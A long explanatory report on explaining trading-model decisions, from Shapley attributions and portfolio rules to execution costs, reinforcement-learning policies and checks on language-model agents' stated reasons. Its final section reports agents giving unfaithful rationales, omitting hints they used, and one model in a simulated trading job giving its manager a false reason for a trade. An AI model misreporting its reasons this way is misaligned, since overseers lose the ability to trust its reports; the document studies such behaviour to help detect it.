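|S| is the number of inputs in the group S, and ! means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, this share is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two. For news, the sum is 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 6 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/3 × 6 = 3.

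### Why removing the news changes the forecast by more than its attribution

Removing the stale article and keeping the other inputs unchanged leaves only M and I, so v falls from 9 to 3 and the forecast falls from 10 to 4, as it did in the replay. Removing the news therefore lowers the forecast by 6, although its attribution is 3.

Both numbers are correct. Momentum and news together produce 6 basis points that neither produces alone. The Shapley value splits this joint effect equally between them, whereas removing the news eliminates all of it. Removing momentum would lower the forecast by 8 basis points, and removing the imbalance would lower it by 1. The three removals add up to 15 basis points, more than the 9 to be explained, because removing momentum and removing news each eliminate the full joint effect.

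An attribution divides a forecast among its inputs, while a counterfactual shows what the model would forecast if an input were different. If the analyst subtracts the 3 attributed to news from the forecast of 10, she will expect a corrected forecast of 7, but the model would actually give 4. The attribution also ranks momentum first, so she may spend her first minute checking a price feed that works. Displaying the joint effect separately would help, with 2 for momentum, 1 for imbalance, 0 for news, and 6 for momentum and news together.

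An analyst can also ask which inputs are enough to preserve a forecast. *Shapley-based Structural Analysis of Neural Calibration for Stochastic Volatility Models* (2026) uses one measure for this and ordinary SHAP for sensitivity, and does not treat them as competing measures. In the brewer's case, momentum and news are enough to preserve 8 of the 9 basis points.

### Choices that change the attribution

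An attribution explains the difference between a forecast and a reference, called the baseline, so changing the baseline changes the attribution. Suppose an engineer compares this morning with the morning when the recall first made the news. The article's sentiment and apparent age are the same on both days, so news gets an attribution of zero, even though the article is the source of the error.

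Many studies use an average as the baseline. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu, 2026) sets an absent input to its average value, while *Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading* (2026) uses 100 typical cases drawn from data for 2015 to 2024. An average over many years is stable, but on a turbulent day nearly every input will differ from it, and the attribution may mostly reflect the turbulence. An analyst who wants to know why this morning is unlike other recent mornings needs a recent baseline. The firm should store the baseline with the decision record, because nobody can reproduce the attribution without it.

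**Correlated inputs.** Suppose a model uses a share's return over the past 60 minutes but not its almost identical return over the past 55, and the 60-minute return adds 4 basis points to the forecast. If the software replaces each absent input independently, it attributes 4 to the 60-minute return and 0 to the 55-minute return. If it estimates absent inputs from those present, it can infer either return from the other, so it attributes 2 to each. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) describes this effect of correlation when the calculation conditions on one variable.

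Independent replacement is better for finding a broken feed, because it attributes none of the forecast to an input the model does not use. But it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a share that fell 3 per cent over the last 60 minutes and rose 3 per cent over the last 55. The forecasts for such cases can be nonsense, and they are still included in the average. According to Liang and colleagues, Kjersti Aas and co-authors showed in 2021 that methods which assume independence can mislead when inputs are correlated, as trading signals often are.

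**Exact or sampled calculation.** Three inputs have 8 combinations, 18 have 262,144 and 40 have about a trillion. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) uses every combination to explain its alerts, which is possible when there are few inputs. For models made of trees, a specialized algorithm computes exact values quickly. Other models usually need an approximation, such as a random sample of the orders in which inputs can be added. In the brewer example, news adds 6 basis points in half the orders and 0 in the rest, so an estimate from 100 random orders is typically off by about 0.3 basis points. With 10,000 orders, the error is about 0.03.

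**Running time.** With 20 inputs, 100 random orders require roughly 2,000 runs of the model, or 200,000 if the software averages over 100 reference cases. Those 200,000 runs take 20 seconds at 0.1 milliseconds each and 200 seconds at 1 millisecond each. The firm in the earlier example had 100 seconds to spare, so the calculation would finish in time only at the faster speed.

Grouping the inputs by the feed that supplies them easily saves time. Five feeds have only 32 combinations, so 100 reference cases require 3,200 runs, which take about 3 seconds at a millisecond each. Grouping also makes the explanation more useful in an emergency, because the analyst can cut off a whole feed more easily than one of its 40 fields.

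Engineers can also approximate Shapley values from the slope of a neural network's output with respect to each input. *KANFormer for Predicting Fill Probabilities via Survival Analysis in Limit Order Books* (2025) does this for forecasts of whether an order will fill. Forecasts about a millisecond ahead depend heavily on the order's place in the queue and the imbalance of volume. Other traders' behaviour matters more over longer horizons, so a single ranking of inputs for all horizons would hide the difference.

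### Surrogate models and counterfactual explanations

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates an opaque one near a single forecast. The best-known method, LIME, makes many slight variations of the inputs, runs the opaque model on each and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variations closer to the original inputs. The analyst then reads the linear model's coefficients.

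How far to vary the inputs is a matter of judgement. Suppose the brewer model ignores any news older than a day. If the software varies the article's age by a few minutes, the forecast never changes and the surrogate gives age no weight. If it varies the age by up to a week, many variations cross the one-day limit and age looks very important. An analyst who saw only the first explanation would dismiss the article's age, which was the actual cause of the forecast.

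In *Why Does My Model Fail?*, Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2020) studied sales forecasts for a Dutch supermarket group and found that LIME named similar inputs as important whether or not the forecast was badly wrong, so it gave little insight into the errors. They proposed showing, for each important input, the range that would have led to a reasonable forecast. For example, one store's staff contracts totalled 9,628 hours, but the range for a reasonable forecast was 4,140 to 6,565. In a study with 75 participants, people who saw such explanations answered 81.1 per cent of objective questions about the model correctly overall.

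This method works when unusual inputs cause the error, as Lucic and colleagues assume they do for large errors. It would probably not catch the stale article, because 30 seconds is a normal age for news. It also requires the correct outcome, which nobody knows while the order is trading.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output, such as "if the news were three days old, the forecast fall would be 4 basis points instead of 10". It is easy to understand, and checking it takes one run of the model. But many different changes would reduce the forecast fall. Software can search for the smallest change, but somebody must first decide how many minutes of news age equal one basis point of momentum.

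For supervision, a firm can avoid the search by preparing counterfactuals for faults it already knows about. The decision record shows when the firm first received near-identical text, so for every trade the system can replace the supplier's timestamp with that date and rerun the model. If the forecast changes a lot, the analyst gets a warning with the likely cause. The check should remove duplicates together, because if two agencies send the stale article, removing only one copy leaves the forecast at 10.

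### Which faults attributions reveal

Attributions are most useful when a fault changes how much one input contributes:

| Fault | Example | Sign in the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Stale feed | An old article arrives with a new timestamp | News contributes on a morning when there is none |
| Wrong unit | A supplier switches from pounds to pence | One contribution is far outside its usual range |
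| Leaked future data | The closing price gets into the noon inputs of a test | One input accounts for most of a suspiciously accurate forecast |
| Reliance on one input | A model follows a single index and little else | The same input dominates trade after trade |

In each case, someone has to know what is normal. A contribution of 3 basis points from news is suspicious only to someone who knows that nothing happened to the brewer this morning. Leaked data has to be found in testing, because a live model cannot receive tomorrow's prices and will just perform worse than it did in testing. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) describes a sensible routine for that stage, which checks whether a single input dominates and whether any inputs push the forecast up in one part of the data and down in another.

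An error that affects every input equally is much harder to see. If a fault doubles all three contributions in the brewer forecast, momentum still accounts for 56 per cent, imbalance for 11 and news for 33. A screen that shows only percentages will look normal, so it should also show the contributions in basis points. Basis points would not help if a reference table confused the brewer with another company, because all three inputs would describe the wrong company's shares and the attribution would still look normal.

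Attributions also don't show that the market has changed. Suppose falling shares used to keep falling and now tend to recover. Momentum still contributes 5 basis points to the forecast fall, as it did when the model was profitable. Cohen and colleagues point out that most financial data is backward-looking, with no guarantee that the future will resemble it. The firm has to compare forecasts with actual prices to discover the change.

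Finally, a model may have learned a pattern that isn't real. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) searched for good models on random data with nothing to predict. With a search budget of 50, its measure of how far backtests exaggerate performance reached a median of 3.31 for XGBoost and 2.65 for random forests, another kind of tree model. SHAP would divide such a model's forecasts among its inputs as neatly as it would a good model's. Testing on later data that had played no part in the search exposed the problem, because performance there stayed close to chance.

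### Early tests of explanation methods

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted false patterns to test whether people would notice one if an explanation pointed to it. For example, they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of the youngest age group, so that a neural network learned to recognise the group by the tag. They also used stripes and blurred backgrounds, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

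Attributions generally highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and looked at images that contained it. They were much less reliable for the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag in models that did not rely on it, so an engineer could have rejected a sound model.

In a second part of the study, 200 people rated whether to deploy a model that recognised dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group received no warning about possible false patterns. This group gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations raised some doubt but did not lead people to clearly reject the model. In the group that had been warned, the median was still 3 with attributions and fell to 2 only with a method that tests for a named concept.

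These results favour checking for known faults over relying on an analyst to spot unfamiliar ones, but they are only indirect evidence about trading. The study's attribution methods were based on gradients and did not include SHAP, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings extend to time series. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposed a way to score explanation methods on this task and argued that some may be able to detect unknown false patterns. Even a high-scoring method helps only if the person reading the explanation notices the problem.

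Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same forecast. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 of them had often encountered this problem. They then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network with seven inputs that predicted reoffending, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement generally increased with the number of inputs, so it is likely to be a bigger problem for trading models with hundreds of them.

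In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Two explanation methods can give different results and both be right, because they answer different questions. The stale article, for example, gets 3 basis points from the Shapley value and 6 from removal. A firm can avoid much of the confusion by deciding beforehand which question the analyst needs answered, and showing the result of one method that answers it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree more. That would make the display tidier, but explanations that agree can still be unfaithful to the model.

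### Recent tests on financial models

Attribution and removal also rank inputs differently in real market data. For the Chinese share forecasts, Han and colleagues ranked groups of inputs by SHAP, and then by how much accuracy fell when they removed each group and retrained the model. Share turnover, which measures how actively investors trade a share, ranked first by SHAP but third by removal, where company size ranked first. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.54, but with only seven groups, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

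Han and colleagues conclude that momentum and volatility can partly replace turnover, and that this should inform plans for failures. Their conclusion is reasonable for a permanent loss of data, when there is time to retrain, but it is less applicable to a feed that fails during trading, because the live model will keep using the weights it learned when turnover was available. To find out how the model behaves in that case, the firm has to test it with turnover removed and without retraining.

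Liang and colleagues attribute a portfolio's results to its inputs, whereas most studies attribute the forecasts. They simulated trading in 346 large American stocks from 2006 to 2024, using 18 signals with XGBoost and a neural network. Their fast approximation had a correlation of 0.76 with estimated Shapley values for XGBoost and 0.90 for the neural network. But only about 10 per cent of the yearly attributions were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and about 5 per cent would be significant by chance if no signal mattered. A risk committee that tries to explain each year's ranking will therefore often be interpreting noise.

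The attributions did contain useful information over longer periods. When the researchers gave more influence to signals that had helped in earlier years and less to those that had hurt, the neural network's Sharpe ratio after costs rose from 0.58 to 0.83. Most of the gain came from trading about half as much. This is good evidence that attributions can improve a portfolio, but not that they can help an analyst find a fault in a single trade.

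An attribution also needs to be stable, since an analyst cannot use a ranking that changes for no good reason. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) ranked the inputs of fraud models on 30 random samples of 200 cases each. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings every time, XGBoost scored 0.99, while two kinds of neural network scored 0.50 and 0.51. Each model had its own version of SHAP, so the difference may come from the model, the SHAP approximation or both. Even so, a score of 0.5 is a concern for a firm that documents its neural networks with a single SHAP ranking.

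*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that SHAP's rankings were more stable than those of the other methods it compared on four tabular datasets. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Shapley values to financial text, reports that rankings fluctuate when attributions are close together but barely move when they are far apart. A display should therefore not rank an input at 3.1 basis points above one at 3.0 if the sampling error is 0.3. *RoSHAP* (2026) treats each attribution as a distribution over many samples, which makes such near-ties visible.

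Retraining is another source of instability. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes how models with the same test error can rely on different inputs and have conflicting explanations. A firm that retrains every night could find that news has suddenly become the top-ranked input, although neither the market nor the model's accuracy has changed. Changes in the market also alter the ranking. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026) cites work on property shares in which the main inputs differed between the financial crisis, the years of low interest rates and the pandemic. Because either cause can change the attributions, it is hard to decide which changes should trigger an alert.

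Neither Han and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues planted a known fault in a trading model to see whether the attributions would reveal it. A firm that can replay decisions from its records can run this test fairly easily. It can take a thousand of last month's decisions, add an old article with a new timestamp to the inputs of a hundred, and count how many of those show an unusual contribution from news. It should also count the false alarms among the other nine hundred.

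## Explaining the order that follows from a forecast

An attribution shows why a model forecasts a price move, but it doesn't explain the order. To turn the forecast into an order, the system also accounts for risk, the shares it already holds, trading costs and limits. Any of these can shrink or enlarge the order, and some can lead the system to sell even when the forecast is for a rise.

### From forecast to order

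In 1952, Harry Markowitz published a method that weighs a portfolio's expected return against its risk. Boyd, Johansson and colleagues (2024), in *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy*, call it the dominant quantitative way to build portfolios in practice. For a single share, a common version comes down to one line:

weight = forecast ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

The weight is the fraction of the strategy's capital, or book, to hold in the share. Variance is the square of volatility, which is the typical size of the share's price moves. Risk aversion is a number the firm chooses, and a higher number gives smaller positions.

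For example, a strategy with a $100 million book might forecast that an asset will rise 9 basis points, or 0.0009, over the next day. If risk aversion is 5 and daily volatility is 2 per cent, the weight is 0.0009 ÷ (5 × 0.0004) = 0.45, a target of $45 million. The firm caps any one position at 30 per cent of the book, and the strategy already holds $10 million of the asset, so the strategy buys $20 million. Without the cap, it would buy $35 million.

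Suppose that a stale article accounts for 6 of the forecast's 9 basis points, as in the brewer example. Without the article, the target is 15 per cent and the purchase is $5 million, so the article added $15 million, or three-quarters of the order. The analyst could not have worked this out from the forecast alone. The article's Shapley value would be a third of the forecast, and removing the article would cut the forecast by two-thirds.

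Rerunning the rule with one thing changed at a time gives her a better explanation:

| What changes | Target before the cap | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $45m | Buy $20m |
| No stale article | $15m | Buy $5m |
| Volatility of 3% instead of 2% | $20m | Buy $10m |
| No cap | $45m | Buy $35m |
| Present holding of $40m instead of $10m | $45m | Sell $10m |

In the last row, the strategy sells a share that is forecast to rise, perhaps because risk staff have just lowered the cap. The cap can also hide a fault. Any forecast of 6 basis points or more produces the same $20 million order, so if a broken feed raised the forecast from 9 to 40, someone watching only the orders would see no difference.

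The record also needs to include the formula. Boyd and colleagues use a common version that divides by twice the risk aversion, which would give a weight of 22.5 per cent here. One system may therefore hold a position twice as large as another's, even though both record a risk aversion of 5.

When a strategy trades several shares, its order in one can depend on its forecast for another. Suppose it trades two brewers, A and B, whose returns each have a volatility of 2 per cent and have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. If both forecasts are 9 basis points, the rule without a cap puts 23 per cent of the book in each. If B's forecast falls to 8, A's weight rises to 72 per cent and the strategy sells B short, at −28 per cent. An explanation of A's forecast can't account for the change in A's weight, because A's forecast hasn't changed.

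Critics say that the method maximises estimation errors. Boyd and colleagues accept that this is true of naive versions, but argue that limits and penalties largely fix the problem by making the optimiser rely less on its data. They also report that a computer can now solve a problem with 100 assets in microseconds, so the system can fill in a table like the one above before the analyst finishes reading the alert.

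### Dividing the order among its causes

An analyst may also want to know why the strategy is trading today when it did not trade yesterday. Suppose yesterday's forecast was 4.5 basis points and the volatility estimate was 3 per cent. The rule then gives a target of $10 million, which equals the present holding. Today the forecast has doubled and the volatility estimate has fallen to 2 per cent.

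Suppose also that buying costs 1 basis point. The strategy should stop buying when one more dollar would add less than that after allowing for risk, which is the same as subtracting 1 basis point from the forecast. The target before the cap falls from $45 million to $40 million. The four effects add up to the order:

| Cause | What changed | Effect if the forecast changes first | Effect if volatility changes first |
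|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 4.5 to 9 basis points | +$10m | +$22.5m |
| Risk | Volatility from 3% to 2% | +$25m | +$12.5m |
| Cost | 1 basis point | −$5m | −$5m |
| Limit | Cap of 30% | −$10m | −$10m |
| **Order** | | **+$20m** | **+$20m** |

The split between forecast and risk depends on which one the software changes first, because each multiplies the effect of the other. Averaging the two columns, as the Shapley value does, gives $16.25 million for the forecast and $18.75 million for risk. On that average, a lower volatility estimate accounts for just over half of the $35 million of buying pressure, and an attribution of the forecast would leave that part out. The estimate might have fallen only because one turbulent day dropped out of the period that the risk model uses.

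Costs also change how much of the order is due to the stale article. Without the article, the forecast would be 3 basis points. Subtracting the cost of 1 basis point gives a target of 10 per cent, which the strategy already holds. It would buy nothing, so the article caused the whole order.

In the simulated American portfolios described earlier, Liang and colleagues found that some short-term signals had little influence on the portfolio's weights but caused a lot of trading, particularly in some periods of stress. A signal could therefore improve results before trading costs but worsen them once those costs were included. An attribution of forecasts would not show this, so a risk officer might defend a signal that was losing the fund money.

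Limits are harder to assign when several signals share them. Durin (2014), in *Signal-wise performance attribution for constrained portfolio optimisation*, starts from an older method that gives each signal and each limit its own running position, so that the positions add up exactly to the portfolio. A signal that has dropped to zero can still cause sales today, because the strategy is selling what it bought on that signal last week. Durin objects that giving limits their own positions can leave a manager with nothing useful to do. If a fund that may not sell short loses money while both its signals look profitable, the loss appears under the ban on short selling, which the manager cannot lift, and she still doesn't know which signal to cut. Durin instead assigns the effect of limits to each signal as extra cost and risk. He does not present this as the final answer, and the method leaves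 out rules such as minimum trade sizes.

### What a binding limit costs

A limit is binding if the strategy would trade differently without it. Its shadow price is the gain from loosening it slightly. Ignoring trading costs, each extra dollar in the share at the cap has a forecast return of 9 basis points and a risk penalty of 5 × 0.0004 × 0.30, or 6 basis points. The shadow price is the difference, 3 basis points, so raising the cap by $1 million appears to be worth about $300 a day after allowing for risk.

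This figure is only as accurate as the forecast. If the article is stale and the true forecast is 3 basis points, the extra million loses about $300 a day. Removing the cap appears to gain $2,250 but loses $6,750. A high shadow price can mean that the limit is blocking an unusually good trade or that it is limiting the losses from a fault, and the analyst should find out which before anyone raises the limit.

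Requests to raise limits may also come at bad times. *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* (2026) examines limits on how far a portfolio's returns may differ from a benchmark's. The shadow price rises in stressed markets when it is measured as above, by expected return minus a penalty for risk, but not when it is measured by return per unit of risk. The rise occurs because expected returns are higher in stressed markets. A screen that shows a shadow price therefore has to show its units, or the trader and the risk officer may argue over different numbers.

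### From the order to the fills

Once the strategy generates an order to buy $20 million of shares, an execution algorithm sets the time, price, size and venue of each child order. *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* (Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues at JPMorgan, 2018) describes the basic trade-off. Buying quickly pushes the price up, while buying slowly leaves more time for the price to rise for other reasons. The algorithm also chooses between a passive order, which waits in the book at a better price and may never fill, and an aggressive one, which pays the seller's price now.

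A useful explanation of a child order covers each of these choices and its closest alternative. For example, the algorithm bought 300 shares at 10.17 because it was 4,000 shares behind schedule. It paid the seller's price because a passive order had only a 20 per cent chance of filling within the minute, and it chose venue B because venue A showed only 100 shares. If it had been on schedule, it would have placed a passive order. The system can write this explanation from recorded values without a language model, provided it also records the options it rejected.

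For the whole order, analysts usually compare the average price paid with the arrival price, which is the midpoint between the best buying and selling quotes when the parent order reached the algorithm. The difference is the shortfall. Suppose the $20 million buys 400,000 shares with an arrival price of $50.00, and the strategy pays $50.06 on average:

| Part | How to measure it | Per share | Basis points | Total |
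|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Midpoint rises to $50.02 before the first child order | 2 cents | 4 | $8,000 |
| Market impact | Average midpoint at the fills is $50.05 | 3 cents | 6 | $12,000 |
| Spread | Average price paid is $50.06 | 1 cent | 2 | $4,000 |
| **Shortfall** | | **6 cents** | **12** | **$24,000** |

Each part suggests a different remedy. Delay may come from a slow system or from a person who took three minutes to approve the order. High impact suggests trading more slowly, and a high spread cost suggests using more passive orders.

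Impact is the least certain of the three. The midpoint may have risen because of the order, because other buyers reacted to the same news, or because the whole market rose. Subtracting the market's move helps, but nobody can observe what the price would have been without the order. The shortfall also leaves out shares that the algorithm failed to buy, so an algorithm that stops buying whenever the price rises can look cheap.

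In this example, the strategy forecast a gain of 9 basis points and assumed a cost of 1, but the actual shortfall was 12. If its rule had used the true cost, it would have bought nothing. An error in the cost estimate can therefore lose money on every trade even when every forecast is correct, which is a good reason to show the assumed cost and the actual shortfall on the same screen.

### Policies that make no forecast

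A reinforcement-learning policy maps the state of the market directly to an action, so there may be no forecast or formula to examine. JPMorgan faced this problem by 2018, when Bacoyannis and colleagues reported that the bank was already running the second generation of a learned system for placing limit orders. An algorithm that reconsiders every second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, compared with about 200 moves in a game of Go, and each decision can consist of several orders at once.

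The researchers split the system into layers. Some policies learned narrow tasks, such as placing a passive order, and others learned how to combine them. They argued that this made it easier to understand what the system did and why, and noted that some jurisdictions require trading algorithms to be explainable. The design is sensible because an analyst can at least ask which layer produced a bad decision. But the paper reports no experiment showing that anyone understood the layered system better.

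Later work uses several ways to explain a policy, and each can mislead in its own way.

Many learned systems estimate an action's value, which is the total expected reward from taking the action now and following the policy afterwards. An engineer can divide this value among the inputs, as with a forecast, but it is usually better to divide the difference in value between two actions. For example, having 300,000 shares left to buy lowers the value of buying now and the value of waiting by almost the same amount. That input will dominate an attribution of either value but explain almost nothing about why the system chose one action over the other.

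The values are also only estimates, and they may be badly wrong in situations that were rare in training. *Enhancing Transparency and Interpretability in AI-Driven Algorithmic Trading* (Portelli, 2026) gives a reason to check attributions of a policy's actions too. Portelli trained four agents to trade the 30 shares of the Dow Jones index, ranked their inputs by SHAP, and hid inputs from simpler models that imitated the agents. For one agent, hiding the top-ranked inputs reduced the imitator's accuracy much more than hiding random ones, as it should. For two others, it reduced accuracy less than hiding random inputs did. An analyst could not safely have used those two rankings to decide which feed to cut off.

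**Parts of the reward.** If the reward combines several goals, the system can learn a separate value for each. Suppose it expects these costs for the rest of an order, in basis points:

| | Spread | Impact | Risk of a price move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 500 shares now | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Wait ten seconds | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The policy buys now because doing so adds 2 basis points in spread and impact, while waiting would add 3 in risk. This is probably the easiest explanation for a trader to use, because it is in the terms traders already use to discuss execution. But it includes only what the designers put into the reward. If the policy had learned to mislead other traders by placing orders and then cancelling them, the table would show a low spread cost and no sign of the deception.

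Portelli links attributions to rewards differently, by fitting a regression to average returns over 60-day windows. His test period had 251 trading days, enough for only about four separate windows, so the results are suggestive at most. He calls the method descriptive and does not claim it shows causes.

An engineer can train a small decision tree to imitate a trading policy's recorded actions. Analysts can read the tree, but it may match the policy on ordinary days and differ from it in rare conditions. Suppose a policy buys after small price falls but sells everything once volatility passes 5 per cent, which happened on 5 of 250 recorded days. A tree without the selling rule matches the policy on 98 per cent of days. In a crash, an analyst who trusts the tree will expect the policy to buy when it will actually sell the whole portfolio.

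Portelli's trees, with 12 to 15 end points each, were much less accurate. They matched the agents' choice of buying, holding or selling on 49 to 58 per cent of days, whereas always guessing an agent's most frequent action would have matched 34 to 45 per cent. He reports how well the trees did in rising and sideways markets but not in falling ones, which were scarce in his test period. One agent's overall match of 49 per cent is lower than its match in both rising markets (68 per cent) and sideways markets (52 per cent), so either the tree did very badly on the remaining days or the figures were calculated differently.

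Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, address the problem of rare states. They point out that whether a trader buys hardly matters most of the time, while a few moments produce most of the profit. Their method therefore gives an imitator more credit for matching the policy in states where one action is much better than the others. It measures this with the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the policy would do in that state.

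They tried this on an agent that bought or sold one unit of an asset using order-book data. A chart of the original model's inputs showed most of them as important, which explained little. The linear imitator revealed a simple rule: buy if more shares are waiting at the best buying price than at the best selling price, and sell if fewer are. An analyst could see at once from the rule, but not from the chart, that it was profitable only because the test ignored trading costs. The method still cannot learn from a crash that isn't in the records, and Cohen and colleagues warn that financial data contains few examples of rare events.

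A firm that owns the policy can run it on invented crashes and compare its actions with the tree's. Dispoto and colleagues mention a related method, VIPER, which builds a tree by checking what the original policy would do in the states the tree reaches. But the firm's test depends on somebody thinking of the right states. *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for photovoltaic in continuous intraday trading* (2025) describes a policy for trading solar power that had a negative median result in only one case, in a Swedish price zone. For a time, the best buying price there was above the best selling price, and the simulated market did not allow for that. The weights in the policy's linear part are readable, but that part accounts for only 56 per cent of the variation in the policy's output.

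**Counterfactual states.** As with a forecast, a program can search for the smallest change in the market that would have changed the action, such as "the policy would have waited if the spread had been 3 cents instead of 2". But the search may return an impossible market, such as one with a wider spread but both quotes unchanged. The explanation also covers only one step. If the policy had waited, it might have bought the same shares two seconds later, so the analyst would be wrong to conclude that the spread decided whether the trade happened.

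### Whether the explanations help people

Research on explaining learned portfolios has mostly tried to show which inputs matter. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (2021), an early example, used a linear model as a reference for interpreting the agent. In *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy* (2024), De la Rica Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca objected that such an explanation is trustworthy only if the linear model is a close approximation. They applied SHAP and LIME to an agent's decisions during trading, whereas the four earlier studies they found had explained only the training stage. This was an advance for supervision because analysts have to judge trades as they happen.

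Some of the papers' conclusions go beyond what the attributions support. *SAMP-HDRL* (2025) uses SHAP to show that attributions are spread across many assets for one agent and concentrated on high-quality assets for another. But the system assigns the high-quality assets to the second agent and the rest to the first, so the attributions largely reflect that design. *Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization* (2025) finds that interest rates and recent volatility dominated its agent's decisions, and concludes that this finding improves trust and is evidence against spurious correlations. But an agent can rely on a spurious pattern in interest rates as easily as on one in prices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) likewise says that its analysis builds trust, but attributions alone cannot establish that people trust a system more.

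Portelli showed twelve novices charts explaining his agents, along with written summaries from language models. On a five-point scale, they rated the explanations 4.1 for clarity and 3.8 for trust on average. On questions about individual explanations, such as whether they would trust one in real trading, trust averaged 3.1. That caution is reassuring, but the ratings measure how the explanations seemed to beginners, and a clear explanation of a faulty policy might have scored just as well.

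## Checking the reasons given by language-model agents

An analyst can read a language-model agent's rationale without studying an attribution chart, but she still has to check whether the stated reasons influenced the trade.

### How an agent arrives at an order

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) describes a typical design. Developers write instructions for the model in ordinary text. Before each decision, software adds the current holdings, recent prices, summaries of news articles and a record of the past few days. The model writes out its reasoning and gives a target share of the portfolio for each asset. Ordinary code then turns the targets into orders.

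Other agents choose what to look up. Qu and Chen (2026), in *CLQT*, gave their agents 19 tools for market data, calculations, news and execution. They tested each model both as a single agent running the whole process and as an investment committee of several agents with fixed roles. In some committees, one agent argues for a trade and another against it before a third decides. The analyst may then receive a summary by the last agent, which can leave out the argument that led to the decision.

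According to Qu and Chen, *When Agents Trade* (2025) tested four agent designs on live stock and cryptocurrency markets and found that the design explained more of the variation in results than the language model did. A firm that rearranges its committee of agents should therefore treat it as a new agent, even if the language model stays the same.

### Why a convincing rationale may be unfaithful

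A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. If it writes the rationale after the order, the rationale may fit the order without matching the calculation that produced it. If it writes the rationale first, that text becomes part of its input and can influence the order, but it may also have no effect.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a case of the latter. The researchers forced an agent to accept the premise that people do not cause global warming, and its final answer barely changed. The paper concludes that the agent was using its reasoning to justify an answer it would have given anyway. Models have strong priors on general-knowledge questions like this one, but they also have priors about well-known companies. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) asked a model to pick the 20 best-value shares from about 500 American companies, using only the financial data supplied. When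 the researchers revealed the ticker symbols, an average of 7 of the 20 picks changed. A rationale that cited only the financial data would have left out this effect.

Models also often fail to mention advice they have been given. *Lie to Me* (2026) put hints into questions for 12 reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, and measured how faithfully they acknowledged the hints. The rate was 35.5 per cent for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer and 53.9 per cent for hints that appealed to someone's opinion. A trading agent regularly receives similar cues from its own earlier decisions and analysts' recommendations. The best and worst models differed by 50 percentage points, so a firm has to test the model it uses.

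Researchers have also observed a model in a simulated trading job giving its manager a false reason for a trade.

### Five checks on one trade

Suppose an agent managing a £10 million fund proposes to buy 30,000 shares in a brewer at £10 each, just after the brewer has published its results. In its rationale, the agent writes that the brewer earned 42p a share when analysts expected 40p, that the purchase is about 1 per cent of the fund, and that the position will typically gain or lose £2,000 a day. It doesn't mention that the shares have risen by 6 per cent over the past 20 days.

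1. **Compare every factual claim with the decision record.** Both earnings figures match. The checker should also look for important facts that the agent left out, and should list them before reading the rationale, because a persuasive rationale may affect what seems important.
2. **Change the input that the rationale cites.** An engineer changes the expected earnings from 40p to 44p, so that the same 42p falls short. She also has to edit any article that mentions the good result, or the agent will receive contradictory information.
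3. **Change inputs that it does not cite.** She restores the earnings and turns the 20-day rise into a fall of 6 per cent.
4. **Repeat each run.** She runs each version 50 times to allow for chance.
5. **Compare the stated size and risk with the order.** The order is worth £300,000, or 3 per cent of the fund. If the shares typically move by 2 per cent a day, the position will gain or lose £6,000. Both figures are three times what the agent wrote.

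The repeated runs might give these results:

| Earnings | 20-day price trend | Runs in which the agent buys, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Above expectations | Up 6% | 46 |
| Below expectations | Up 6% | 45 |
| Above expectations | Down 6% | 7 |
| Below expectations | Down 6% | 6 |

Chance could easily explain a difference of one run, but not a drop from 46 to 7. The agent bought because the price was rising, and the earnings it cited made no measurable difference. In the 45 purchases after disappointing earnings, it may well cite the strength of the brand instead, which would be further evidence that it chooses reasons to suit the trade.

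The last row covers the case where either input alone is enough to make the agent buy. If the agent bought whenever either the earnings or the trend was good, changing one at a time would have no effect, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Buying a rising share isn't necessarily a mistake. But an analyst who believes the rationale about earnings will keep the position as long as earnings look good, and won't worry about the order if the price feed breaks.

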